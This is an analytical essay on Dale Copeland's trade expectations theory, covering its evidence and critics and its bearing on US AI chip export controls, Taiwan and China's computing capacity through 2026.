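# Copeland's Trade Expectations Theory, Chip Export Controls and US–China AI Rivalry

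## What does trade expectations theory say, and how good is the evidence for it?

Trade expectations theory tries to explain when trade between great powers leads to peace and when it leads to war. Dale Copeland, a scholar of international relations at the University of Virginia, published it in an article in 1996 and expanded it into a book in 2015. He argues that a state that depends on foreign goods and markets tends to keep the peace while its leaders expect continued access to them, and becomes more likely to fight once they expect to lose that access. He tested the theory on conflicts from the French Revolution to the end of the Cold War. The theory bears on current US–China relations because the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and most of those chips come from Taiwan, which China claims.

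Liberals and realists, the two main schools of international relations, disagree about whether trade makes war more or less likely. Liberals hold that trade raises the opportunity cost of war, which is the value a state gives up by fighting. Richard Cobden made this case in the 1850s, and Norman Angell restated it just before the First World War. Realists point out that no authority stands above states to guarantee their supplies. A state that buys its oil abroad can lose it in a crisis, and may fight to control the source. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review of Copeland's book, accepts that considerable evidence supports each view. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, observes that the number of militarised disputes between states has not fallen since the Second World War, although trade and investment have tied countries more closely together.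 The number of states has also grown, so that count alone cannot show whether trade reduces conflict.

Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, started from two periods that challenge both liberal and realist accounts of trade and war. Liberals struggle to explain why the European powers went to war in 1914 despite record trade. Realists cannot explain the timing, because trade had already been high for thirty years. Germany and Japan relied on foreign supplies more in the 1920s than in the late 1930s, yet they turned to war in the later decade. Copeland concluded that both schools considered the level of trade at a given moment but not how leaders expected it to change.

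### The theory step by step

Copeland defines a state's dependence as everything it would lose if trade were cut off. Suppose that its economy produces 100 units without trade, and that open trade with a partner raises this to 110. To reach 110, the state specialises, giving up some industries and building others around imported oil and materials. If the partner then cuts off trade, output drops to 85, so the state's dependence is 25 units. On Copeland's reading, liberals had counted only the 10 units of lost gains. Richard Rosecrance, who gave the liberal argument its fullest modern form in 1986, treated a loss of foreign energy much like a loss of foreign fashions, as a matter of consumer choice. Realists had concentrated on the other 15 units, the fall below the original 100.

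Leaders care about the trade they expect over the coming years, so a state with busy trade today may place a negative value on continued peace if it expects its partners to shut it out. Copeland sees Germany before 1914 this way. The Soviet Union in the early 1970s traded little with the West but expected to trade much more, and Copeland argues that this expectation made Moscow more accommodating.

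Leaders then compare the expected value of peace with the expected value of war, which depends largely on relative power. A large state attacking a small neighbour may expect to gain whatever happens to trade. Between near equals, a state usually expects to lose more than it gains from war. Trade expectations should matter most in these cases, because a state may still choose war if it expects peace to leave it even worse off. This is a form of preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later.

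In this invented example, the gain from trade and the loss from a cut-off follow Copeland's illustration, but the value of war and the probabilities do not come from him. Continued trade is worth +10 to the more dependent state, measured against self-sufficiency. A cut-off is worth −15 and war is worth −5. If *p* is the chance that trade continues, the value of peace is 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*), or 25*p* − 15.

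The same calculation can be done for the partner, using figures from Copeland's reply to three reviewers in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), published by the scholarly network H-Diplo. The partner gains 7 units from trade and would fall to 95 after a cut-off, so its dependence is 12 and its value of peace is 12*p* − 5.

| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace, more dependent state | Value of peace, less dependent state |
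|---|---|---|
| 90% | +7.5 | +5.8 |
| 60% | 0 | +2.2 |
| 40% | −5 | −0.2 |
| 30% | −7.5 | −1.4 |
| 0% | −15 | −5 |

At a 90% chance of continued trade, the more dependent state does far better by staying at peace. At 30%, peace is worth −7.5, so war, at −5, looks better. Peace and war are equal at 40%. If war is also worth −5 to the less dependent state, that state never does better by fighting, even when it is certain that trade will end. This is why Copeland sees the more dependent state as the likely initiator. The more dependent a state is, the more it gains from good expectations and loses from bad ones.

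The break-even point depends on the expected value of war. If war were worth −12 to the more dependent state, the chance of continued trade would have to fall below 12% before fighting looked better. If war were worth less than −15, no forecast about trade, however bleak, would make fighting look better. For this calculation, Copeland explicitly assumes that leaders are risk-neutral and give trade ten years away the same weight as trade next year.

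A dependent state's expectations of future trade change for reasons it often cannot control. *On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017) lists the six reasons Copeland gives in his book. The less dependent state may worry about its partner's dealings with other great powers or its partner's economic growth. It may intervene because of disorder in a small country or another great power's move against a third party. It may run short of the raw materials it used to sell, or its legislature may block its executive's trade policy.

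A state's conduct also matters because it can start a trade-security spiral. A state that sends forces abroad to protect its commerce can look aggressive. Its partner restricts trade as a precaution, the state becomes more pessimistic and more assertive, and further restrictions follow. According to a Law & Liberty review of Copeland's later work, leaders who see this danger often respond with caution and try to keep a reputation for moderation. A dependent state can also try to regain access by making concessions, but Copeland argues that its partner may demand too much. In his extreme example, the partner demands that the state disarm and accept occupation, which no government would do to save its trade.

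### The forty case periods

The 2015 book, which has the same main title as the article, tries to test the theory against the diplomatic history of the great powers from 1790 to 1991. Copeland regarded this period as favourable to liberal theories and therefore a hard test for his own. He used documents to study what leaders were thinking, including what they expected from trade, when they made their decisions. The book won the International Studies Association's Best Book Award for 2017, according to the University of Virginia.

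Copeland's unit of analysis is the "case period", which can contain several wars or none. Hu (2021), in *贸易预期与大国冲突前景*, a Chinese-language review of the book, explains how Copeland separated the periods. The wars of 1803 to 1815 count as one because French ambitions under Napoleon drove them all. The years 1943 to 1945 contain two, one on the contest over Iranian oil and one on the postwar order in Europe, because the disputes centred on different regions. Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, a favourable account, quotes his main finding, that interdependence "played a moderate to strong causal role" in thirty of the forty periods.

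Copeland judged that trade expectations theory helped to explain leaders' decisions in 26 of those thirty periods. This is the book's figure of 86.7%, and it amounts to 65% of all forty periods. He found support in 11 of the thirty for a rival theory he calls economic realism, in which dependent states assume the worst and seize what they need when they can, and in 3 for liberalism. The counts exceed thirty because one period can support several theories. Hu reports that trade expectations theory gave a strong explanation on its own in 14 periods, and that in another 9 its logic was at least as prominent as that of economic realism.

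The 86.7% figure is one scholar's judgement of how often the theory fits events whose outcomes he already knew, so it doesn't measure how well the theory predicts. It also doesn't mean that bad trade expectations lead to war 87% of the time, because some of the 26 cases are periods in which tension eased, such as the end of the Cold War.

### Objections and replies

Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, objected that the study covers only periods that ended in crisis or war. It omits, for example, the long calm between the United States and Britain after their quarrel over Venezuela in 1895–96, so it cannot show whether trade helped to keep that peace. Copeland replied that he wanted to learn how often interdependence played any role in a turn to war or crisis, or in the end of a long rivalry. He had also included marginal cases that counted against his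 theory, such as the Belgian crisis of 1830, to avoid a charge of selection bias.

That reply addresses the suspicion that he picked convenient wars, but not his omission of the quiet decades, which two later reviews also criticize. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, argues that trade may keep states from becoming rivals at all, so a study of rivals will miss this effect. Morelli and Sonno add that the bias runs against liberal theory in particular, since liberals would expect their best evidence to be wars that never happened. This seems to me the most damaging criticism of the book's scorecard.

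Estimating how likely a state with bleak trade expectations is to go to war also requires a count of the periods when states had such expectations but did not fight, which the book does not provide.

Fordham's second complaint was that the book treats some periods too thinly, settling them in a few sentences. Forty periods of archival history are probably more than one person can cover in a career. Fordham also found the definitions loose, because China counts as a great power in the Opium War but not in the Korean War. Copeland answered that the short entries are mostly the ten periods that have little to do with commerce, where he accepted the consensus of historians. He offered to drop the two Sino-Japanese wars that Fordham questioned. Neither counts as support for his theory, so dropping them would raise the share of supporting periods from 26 of 40 to 26 of 38, or 68%. Hu raises the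 harder problem that Copeland never specifies how pessimistic leaders must be before conflict becomes likely. Copeland uses the documents to judge whether expectations were good or bad, which leaves him a lot of room to make a case fit.

Fordham also doubted that the theory is new. He argued that liberals use current trade as a stand-in for the trade that war would destroy, so using expected trade instead only measures the opportunity cost correctly. Gartzke agrees that every opportunity-cost argument is about the future. Copeland answered that liberals leave out the cost of adjusting to a cut-off (the −15 in the example) and that they focus on welfare, while he focuses on national security. Their disagreement about domestic politics matters more than whether the theory is new. Copeland gives domestic politics in the state that starts a war a minor role. Fordham replied that politics determines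 who leads, and that a system that removes moderates may produce leaders who would choose war when others with the same trade forecast would not.

Patrick Shea, another of the reviewers, asked how far ahead leaders look. He argued that a fear about next year should not weigh the same as a fear about the next century, and that a state that has lost its trade can, over time, rebuild the industries it gave up and return to 100 units. Copeland replied that relative position is what counts. If the state needs five years to get back to 100 while its rivals grow to 115, 120 and 130, it has lost ground that it may never recover. This reply explains why eventual recovery might not reassure anyone, but it gives no time horizon, so the theory is little help in predicting when a worried state will act.

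Richard Maass admired the case studies but found the theory chapters less satisfying. He thought economic realism was a straw man, since no realist believes that states start wars as soon as they notice a vulnerability. Copeland replied that economic realism helps explain more than a quarter of his forty periods. Maass also asked why the less dependent state would trade at all if trade makes its rival relatively stronger. Copeland answered that trade brings that state cooperation and leverage, citing American trade with China from 1985 to 2010 as an example.

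Maass also objected that the theory describes two states trading with each other, while most of the cases concern great powers competing over third regions. Copeland replied that his theory already includes third parties among the reasons expectations change. His later book gives them more space. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly describes the book's three "realms" of trade: areas that a great power dominates, neutral states that trade with everyone, and areas that a rival dominates.

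Cause and effect may also run the other way. Gartzke notes that states likely to fight tend to trade less in the first place, as when Washington discouraged Western trade with the Soviet Union. An existing rivalry might then cause both a trade restriction and a later war. Copeland acknowledged in 1996 that fear of war can reduce trade and so feed back into the incentive to fight, but Gartzke thinks the book dismisses the problem too easily. He also doubts that trade is often large enough to matter. In his own research on the years since 1945, fewer than 4% of pairs of states traded so much that losing it would fundamentally change how much a war would cost them.

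Copeland's interpretations of particular wars are also open to dispute. He noted that none of the three H-Diplo reviewers had challenged his interpretation of 1904 or 1914, but Snyder's review did. Hu, citing Snyder, points out that Britain was not restricting German trade before 1914. Britain was Germany's largest trading partner, and Germany's trade surplus was growing. Copeland holds that German leaders had good reason to expect Britain to close its empire to them later. Both can be true, but if Germany's own provocations were the main threat to its trade, its leaders' pessimism about trade was partly a result of the aggression it is supposed to explain.

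### Statistical tests

Large statistical studies of trade and war mostly measure current trade, and they disagree about whether it reduces conflict. Morelli and Sonno trace much of the disagreement to how the studies measure trade. John Oneal and Bruce Russett measured trade relative to the size of the economy and found that trade reduces conflict. Katherine Barbieri used each partner's share of a country's total trade and did not find that benefit.

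*Preferential Trade Agreements and Trade Expectations Theory* (Peterson and Rudloff 2015) is the most direct test of expectations. Governments usually sign a preferential trade agreement before it takes effect, so for a time they can expect better trade without yet having it. This lets the study separate the effect of expecting trade from the effect of trade itself. Using data from 1957 to 2000, Peterson and Rudloff found that signed agreements reduced conflict, while those already in force had no statistically significant effect. The result fits Copeland's theory well, but it concerns expectations of better trade and is little evidence of what states do when they expect to be cut off. Governments whose relations are already improving may also be more willing to sign, which could explain some of the reduction in conflict.

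Morelli and Sonno examined the fearful side of the theory indirectly. They measured how much of two countries' total trade was with each other, and whether only one of them had oil near the border. Pairs that traded more with each other had less conflict, and pairs with such lopsided oil had more. They then split the pairs by how unequally the two countries relied on foreign inputs for their exports. Where reliance was similar, trade was still linked to less conflict, but the link between oil and conflict was not significant. Where reliance was very unequal, the oil link was significant and the trade link was not. This agrees with Copeland's view that vulnerability can cancel the peaceful effect of trade, but they call the analysis preliminary, and it doesn't measure what leaders expected.

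### Chips and export controls

Companies train and run AI models on very large numbers of advanced chips, which are the most capable processors and memory. Firms such as Nvidia design the processors but leave the manufacturing to others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, largely in Taiwan. TSMC relies on machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines for the finest patterns. Steps like these are called chokepoints because one or a few firms control them and buyers cannot readily find a replacement. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or require a license for it. American controls cover chips and chip-making equipment, including some goods that foreign companies make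 abroad with American technology, so they can apply to TSMC as well as Nvidia.

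## What does Copeland himself conclude about chips and Taiwan?

Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, compared China's need for Taiwanese chips with Japan's need for imported oil in 1941. Japan lost access to American oil that July and attacked the United States in December. Copeland has studied the Japanese case in detail and bases much of his thinking about China on it.

### Japan from 1930 to 1941

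In the 1920s Japan expanded its trade with the other great powers, signed arms-control agreements with the United States and followed a moderate foreign policy associated with Shidehara Kijuro, its foreign minister for much of the decade. In 1930, as the Great Depression set in, the Smoot-Hawley Act sharply raised US tariffs. Copeland said in *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, that Japan lost two-thirds of its trade within a year and a half. He blamed the tariffs, although the Depression would have shrunk Japan's exports even without them. In September 1931, while Shidehara was still in office, Japan invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China.

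A trade-security spiral followed. Japan tightened its hold on its neighbours to secure materials and markets, and each move gave Britain and the United States more reason to restrict exports to it. In July 1941 Japanese troops entered southern Indochina, within reach of the Dutch East Indies' oil. Washington froze Japan's assets on 26 July, which effectively cut off its trade and oil. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years. Copeland estimates that the oil restrictions were making Japan decline by about 20% a year, though he did not explain in the interview how he reached that figure. Even if Japan had eventually recovered, he argues, the oil-rich United States and Soviet Union would have overtaken it in regional military power.

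Japan first tried to get the oil back by negotiation. In his reply to the reviewers in McAllister and colleagues, Copeland counted three rounds of talks in 1941 and dated the definite turn to war to late November, when it was clear that President Franklin Roosevelt would not relent. In return for oil, the United States demanded that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its forces from China and Indochina. Copeland argues that Roosevelt came close to a deal but pulled back because he expected Japan to use the oil to attack the Soviet Union, which was already fighting a German invasion. He says Roosevelt kept the sanctions knowing that they would draw Japan south instead.

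Copeland calls this explanation controversial. In *American reaction*, the historian Akira Iriye instead thinks that by late 1941 Roosevelt had become less worried about a Soviet collapse and was therefore more willing to negotiate. Roosevelt might even have resumed oil sales if Japan left South-East Asia and promised not to attack the British and Dutch empires.

Copeland's account also makes 1941 an awkward example of the value of keeping trade open. He agreed with Shea that Japan was determined to attack either north or south, which implies that American oil would have changed Japan's target but not prevented a war. Japan had also been fighting in China for four years by then, so it was already aggressive before the embargo.

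Fordham put more weight on Japanese politics. He argued that assassinations and other pressures had left the country with leaders who cared so much about its rank as a great power that they accepted a war many of them expected to lose. He left the final judgement to specialists on Japan. Copeland replied that opinion in Tokyo was still divided in 1941 and that those who wanted a deal prevailed through all three rounds of talks. In his account, the emperor and his ministers accepted war only as the lesser evil. He also denied that Japan's moderation in the 1920s owed much to Shidehara or to the democracy of the period.

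The divisions Copeland found are good evidence that militarists had not simply taken over, but they do not show whether other leaders would have met American demands and left China. The selection Fordham describes would have mattered most for that decision.

### The 2022 article

In a *Foreign Affairs* article published on 23 August 2022, three weeks after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi angered Beijing by visiting Taiwan, Copeland concluded that China's whole prospect of catching up with the United States depended on advanced chips from Taiwan. He wrote that China relied on the island for more than 90% of its high-tech chips. Chinese factories could make some chips with transistors smaller than 15 or even 10 nanometres, but to stay at the front in AI, self-driving vehicles and smartphones, China needed chips below seven or five nanometres, which he said only Taiwan could mass-produce at high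 quality. He argued that if Chinese officials suspected Washington might cut off the supply, they might decide to take Taiwan at once to avoid long-term decline.

Copeland thought that dependence was also restraining China, because Beijing knew that sanctions like those on Russia would devastate the Chinese economy. After Pelosi's visit, China held large military exercises and fired missiles, but its economic reprisals mostly targeted Taiwanese farm exports and did not touch semiconductors. Copeland argued that whether this restraint lasted would depend largely on American policy, which shaped Beijing's expectations "not just in overall trade but in high-tech trade".

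Copeland therefore advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it would keep receiving chips from Taiwan, though not the Dutch machines needed to make them. He expected President Xi Jinping to object, since China would still rely on outsiders for a technology that its economy and armed forces need.

This advice follows from the theory. But withholding the machines also keeps China dependent, so the plan works only while Beijing believes the assurance. Japan's leaders did not want to rely on such assurances. ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, an interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, describes self-reliance as Japan's main foreign policy priority before the war.

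Copeland cited an unnamed "prominent Chinese economist" to show that an invasion over chips was not far-fetched. He wrote that in June 2022 she had called for China to invade Taiwan and take its chip plants if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She was Chen Wenling, chief economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research group overseen by China's state planning agency. Chen made the remarks in a speech on 30 May, according to Business Insider, and it appeared online in early June. The Japan Times (2022) translated her as saying that "we must recover Taiwan" if the West imposed "destructive sanctions", and that "we must seize TSMC", especially to rebuild supply chains. In a longer extract from CCAS, an Indian research group, she also urged China to prepare for American containment and to slow any attempt to cut its supply chains.

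Copeland's paraphrase is fair, but the speech gives his argument only limited support. Chen was talking about sanctions on the whole economy, whereas Copeland was warning about the loss of chips alone. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *"We Must Seize TSMC" Urges Senior Chinese Economist* that the severe sanctions on Russia came only after it invaded Ukraine. China would probably face similar sanctions only if it attacked Taiwan. Chen's institute has close ties to the state, but her speech is not evidence of what China's leaders expect or intend. For his historical cases, Copeland could read records of what leaders told one another, but no comparable records from Beijing are public today.

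Washington went further than Copeland had advised. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* dates the first disclosure of new restrictions to 1 September, nine days after his article, and the full announcement to 7 October. The rules stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. TSMC manufactured these chips, so the United States was withholding some of the products whose supply Copeland had wanted it to guarantee. China could still buy many other chips made in Taiwan, including those for phones.

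### Deterring and reassuring China

Copeland set out his wider advice in *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), a history of American foreign policy that ends with the rivalry with China. Responsible Statecraft summarises his advice as keeping enough US military strength in East Asia to deter Chinese expansion, while assuring Beijing that trade will continue as long as it avoids aggression. Copeland warns that all-out economic containment or interference in China's domestic politics could push Beijing towards conflict over Taiwan or the South China Sea.

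The book considers several possible futures for China rather than forecasting one. According to Nathaniel Smith's review for the Independent Institute, Copeland asks whether China's economy will overtake America's or level off, and whether its leaders will keep seeking security rationally or turn to glory and the spread of Chinese socialism. This gives the character of leaders more weight than it had in Copeland's reply to Fordham.

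Copeland rejects the view of the American scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley that China has already peaked. This matters for preventive war because a state that still expects to rise has less reason to start one. He also concludes that governments should not worsen a rival's economic decline, again using Japan in 1941 as his example. Smith thought that President Biden's tariffs of May 2024 did the opposite of what Copeland recommends.

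Copeland worries about trade policy and also about talk of war. In *How to Avoid a U.S.-China War*, an episode of The Jacob Shapiro Podcast, he argued that people who predict an invasion of Taiwan are helping to bring it about.

### The 2025 interview

In July 2025, almost three years after the October 2022 rules, an Odd Lots host asked Copeland whether restrictions had spurred China to develop its own technology. He answered that China had been trying to do so anyway and that the restrictions had slowed it down. He rejected the alternative of letting America's most advanced technology flow freely into China. He said he favoured continued restrictions, while acknowledging that there were ways around them.

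In 2022, Copeland had argued that China should get chips but not the machines used to make them. He did not repeat that distinction in the interview. He defended limits on the most advanced technology in general, with the Dutch machines as his main example of what to withhold.

He also thought an attack on Taiwan "very unlikely". By his figures, China's exports and imports equal 38% of its GDP, and it trades with countries it does not control. An invasion would put forty years of growth at risk. He cited a Bloomberg estimate that sanctions after an invasion would shrink China's economy by 17%.

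Earlier in the conversation, however, he used nearly the same Bloomberg figure, 15–17%, for the cost to China of a full decoupling, meaning a general break in trade between the two economies. These are different events. If decoupling alone cost China that much, China would already have suffered much of the loss that now discourages it from invading, and the threat of sanctions would deter it far less.

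Copeland therefore saw the main danger in full decoupling. He expected American tariffs on China to settle at perhaps 35%, and contrasted this with the 1941 embargo, when Japan could get no oil from the United States or its allies. He welcomed Biden's assurance to Xi in 2023 that the United States was "de-risking" (reducing its exposure to China in sensitive areas), not decoupling. He was also encouraged that Donald Trump cut tariffs on China to about 30% in May 2025, after raising them to 145% in April. He offered to bet $100 that Trump would not decouple.

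When asked how to measure expectations, Copeland described a scale from certainty that trade will continue to certainty that nothing can restore it. He placed Japan in November 1941 at the second extreme. A government near the middle usually hedges, looks for other partners and waits.

### Whether the two positions fit

Copeland warned in 2022 that even the fear of losing Taiwanese chips might lead China to attack. By 2025 China had lost legal access to the best AI chips, yet he supported restrictions and thought an attack was very unlikely. He did not present this as a change of mind.

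The positions are consistent if leaders judge their trade as a whole. Chinese leaders could be nearly certain that they will not get the most advanced chips and still expect to sell phones, cars and machinery around the world. Their overall trade expectations would then be good, and war would put all of that trade at risk.

We can test this reading with the invented example used earlier to explain the theory, where continued trade was worth +10, a complete cut-off −15 and war −5. Suppose a partner refuses to sell one product, but there is a 90% chance that all other trade continues.

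| Effect of losing the product | Value of the remaining trade | Value of peace |
|---|---|---|
| The economy adjusts at modest cost | +8 | +5.7 |
| Much of the economy cannot work without it | −8 | −8.7 |

In the first case, peace is still much better than war. In the second, the shortage is so severe that war at −5 looks better, even though the other trade will almost certainly continue. The result depends on how badly the economy needs the missing product.

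Copeland's remarks suggest that chips could belong in the second row. He said of rare earths in the 2025 interview that a small import can be indispensable, just as a car cannot run without fuel even though fuel may be only 1% of its weight. In 2022 he compared Taiwanese chips to oil, which puts them in the same class. He also said in the interview that the most advanced chips are essential to AI and that China knows it is falling further behind each year. He was explaining why the restrictions work, but in his theory such expected decline is also a motive for preventive war.

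His historical parallel raises the same difficulty. He told Bloomberg that the best lesson for Washington was Britain's treatment of its American colonies from 1750 to 1776, when Britain restricted the trade of a rising economy and ended up at war with it. Chip controls are much narrower, but they also aim to hold back a rising economy.

Chips differ from oil, however, in ways that weaken the comparison behind Copeland's 2022 warning and make his 2025 position more plausible. Japan burned its oil and expected to run out within two years. A data centre can keep using the chips it already has, and China can make less advanced ones at a higher cost. The damage therefore builds up more slowly, which gives Beijing time to hedge. Japan could also hope to pump oil from the fields it captured, whereas Copeland noted in 2022 that an invasion might destroy Taiwan's chip plants.

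China did not attack Taiwan between the October 2022 rules and the interview. That fits the later position better, but it is weak evidence because the theory sets no time by which a pessimistic state should act.

The two positions are compatible if the restrictions remain narrow and Beijing expects them to stay that way. Copeland did not say in either the article or the interview how many products Washington could withhold before de-risking became decoupling, or how to tell in advance which products an economy can do without. AI chips are a hard case because their importance is still changing. As growth and military power come to depend more on AI, these chips become more like the fuel in his example.

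## What have the controls done to China's access to chips and its expectations?

Since 2022 the United States has repeatedly tightened limits on selling AI chips to China, but it has also allowed some sales to resume. Beijing has begun to reject chips that Washington was willing to license.

### The controls since October 2022

The rules of 7 October 2022 required licenses to sell China the fastest AI chips and the equipment to make its own advanced chips. The Biden administration said it wanted to slow China's military modernisation. But three weeks earlier, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, which Beijing could read as a plan to hold back China's whole economy.

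Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the limits to cover them, again citing military uses of AI. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, along with more chip-making equipment, and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers. Officials now said they meant to impair China's ability to make advanced chips itself. This stated aim may have hurt Beijing's expectations more than the lost sales did, because it implied that Washington would obstruct China's domestic production as well as its purchases abroad.

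President Trump's policy has been less consistent. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the limits, then allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

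On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half-owned by them, to stop them from buying through subsidiaries. China responded with broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule on hold until 10 January 2027.

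In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), BIS issued a rule in January to judge applications case by case. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in August 2026.

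Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The meetings produced new bodies to manage trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs, better communication about AI risks and a longer trade truce (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Advanced chips remained in dispute.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day a new US chip rule took effect. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives such companies a large amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the hardware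 used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 older processors. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks buyers there may pass them on to China.

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The rule's text, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, gives a blunter aim, which is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. That aim covers models for civilian uses, such as shopping assistants, as well as models for weapons.

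Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping H200s to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In early December, Congress had three pending bills to tighten the controls, and the trade truce had five weeks left.

### China's computing power

China's own chips are far behind. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. They attribute the gap to chips, because China has plenty of electricity. They attribute Huawei's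 lag in chips to the export controls.

Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips are less powerful. As a result, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the December 2024 rules restricted. Epoch AI, the research group that published both estimates, expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. It also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Together, these changes would cut the overall gap by only about half.

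Chinese companies are nonetheless using domestic chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. An earlier report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, had found that DeepSeek ran its models mostly on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next one. Training is harder to move to domestic chips because it ties thousands of chips together for weeks. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

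Foreign chips still matter a lot, including illegal ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). Cottier and Bye put Horinger's capacity for AI at no more than 286 megawatts, so the smuggled chips represent more than five times as much power, and Nvidia's chips do more with each watt. Nvidia now says it will make smaller cloud companies verify who uses its chips and where, as Stepansky (2026) reports in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*.

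Renting foreign computing power was the other large source. In October 2026 ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that China would rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The November rule threatens most of that growth. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to move training back to China while still running finished models abroad.

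China trails the United States by far less in models than in chips. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) puts the American lead in models at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. He attributes China's ability to stay close to smuggled chips, rented chips and training on the output of American models. Washington and the American AI companies acted against all three in November, so the size of the gap before then is a poor guide to its future size.

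### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that open sales would speed up the development of both a rival's military and its AI industry. AI can help with hacking, weapons design and intelligence work, and a chip sold to an internet company can run AI for any of these purposes. CSIS argues that the controls are more about AI than about semiconductors, because the most capable AI systems need enormous and growing amounts of computing power.

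*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), estimates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China could then build some of the world's largest data centres, narrow the gap in models and compete with American companies for customers abroad. Deliveries so far have been much smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the three months to 25 October.

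Epoch AI's forecasts count against the usual argument against the controls, at least for this decade. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others argue that controls push China to replace American chips sooner and that sales would keep it dependent, a view Huang has pressed in Washington. But Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, however much Beijing wants it to. China's drive for self-sufficiency also began before the controls, so more sales might not end it.

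According to Copeland's theory, the controls have a drawback that these estimates don't include, because the better they work, the more reason China's leaders have to expect decline. Supporters of the controls may welcome CFR's prediction that China's shortage will become "more acute over time, not less", but if Beijing shares that prediction, it has a bleak view of China's future.

### What Beijing appears to expect

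Chinese leaders worried about relying on foreign technology well before 2022. In 2016 Xi called dependence on others for core technology China's greatest hidden danger. In March 2023, five months after the first chip rules, he said Western countries led by the United States were pursuing the "all-round containment" of China. He had rarely accused the United States by name in this way.

His tone with Trump has been warmer. In Shenzhen he described relations as generally stable and spoke of managing differences, according to Ng. Two days earlier, his foreign ministry had called the new chip rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports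 that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for more talks.

Governments write such statements for an audience, so they are weak evidence of what leaders privately expect. But they suggest that Beijing separates chips, where it describes US policy as hostile, from the wider relationship, which it still wants to preserve.

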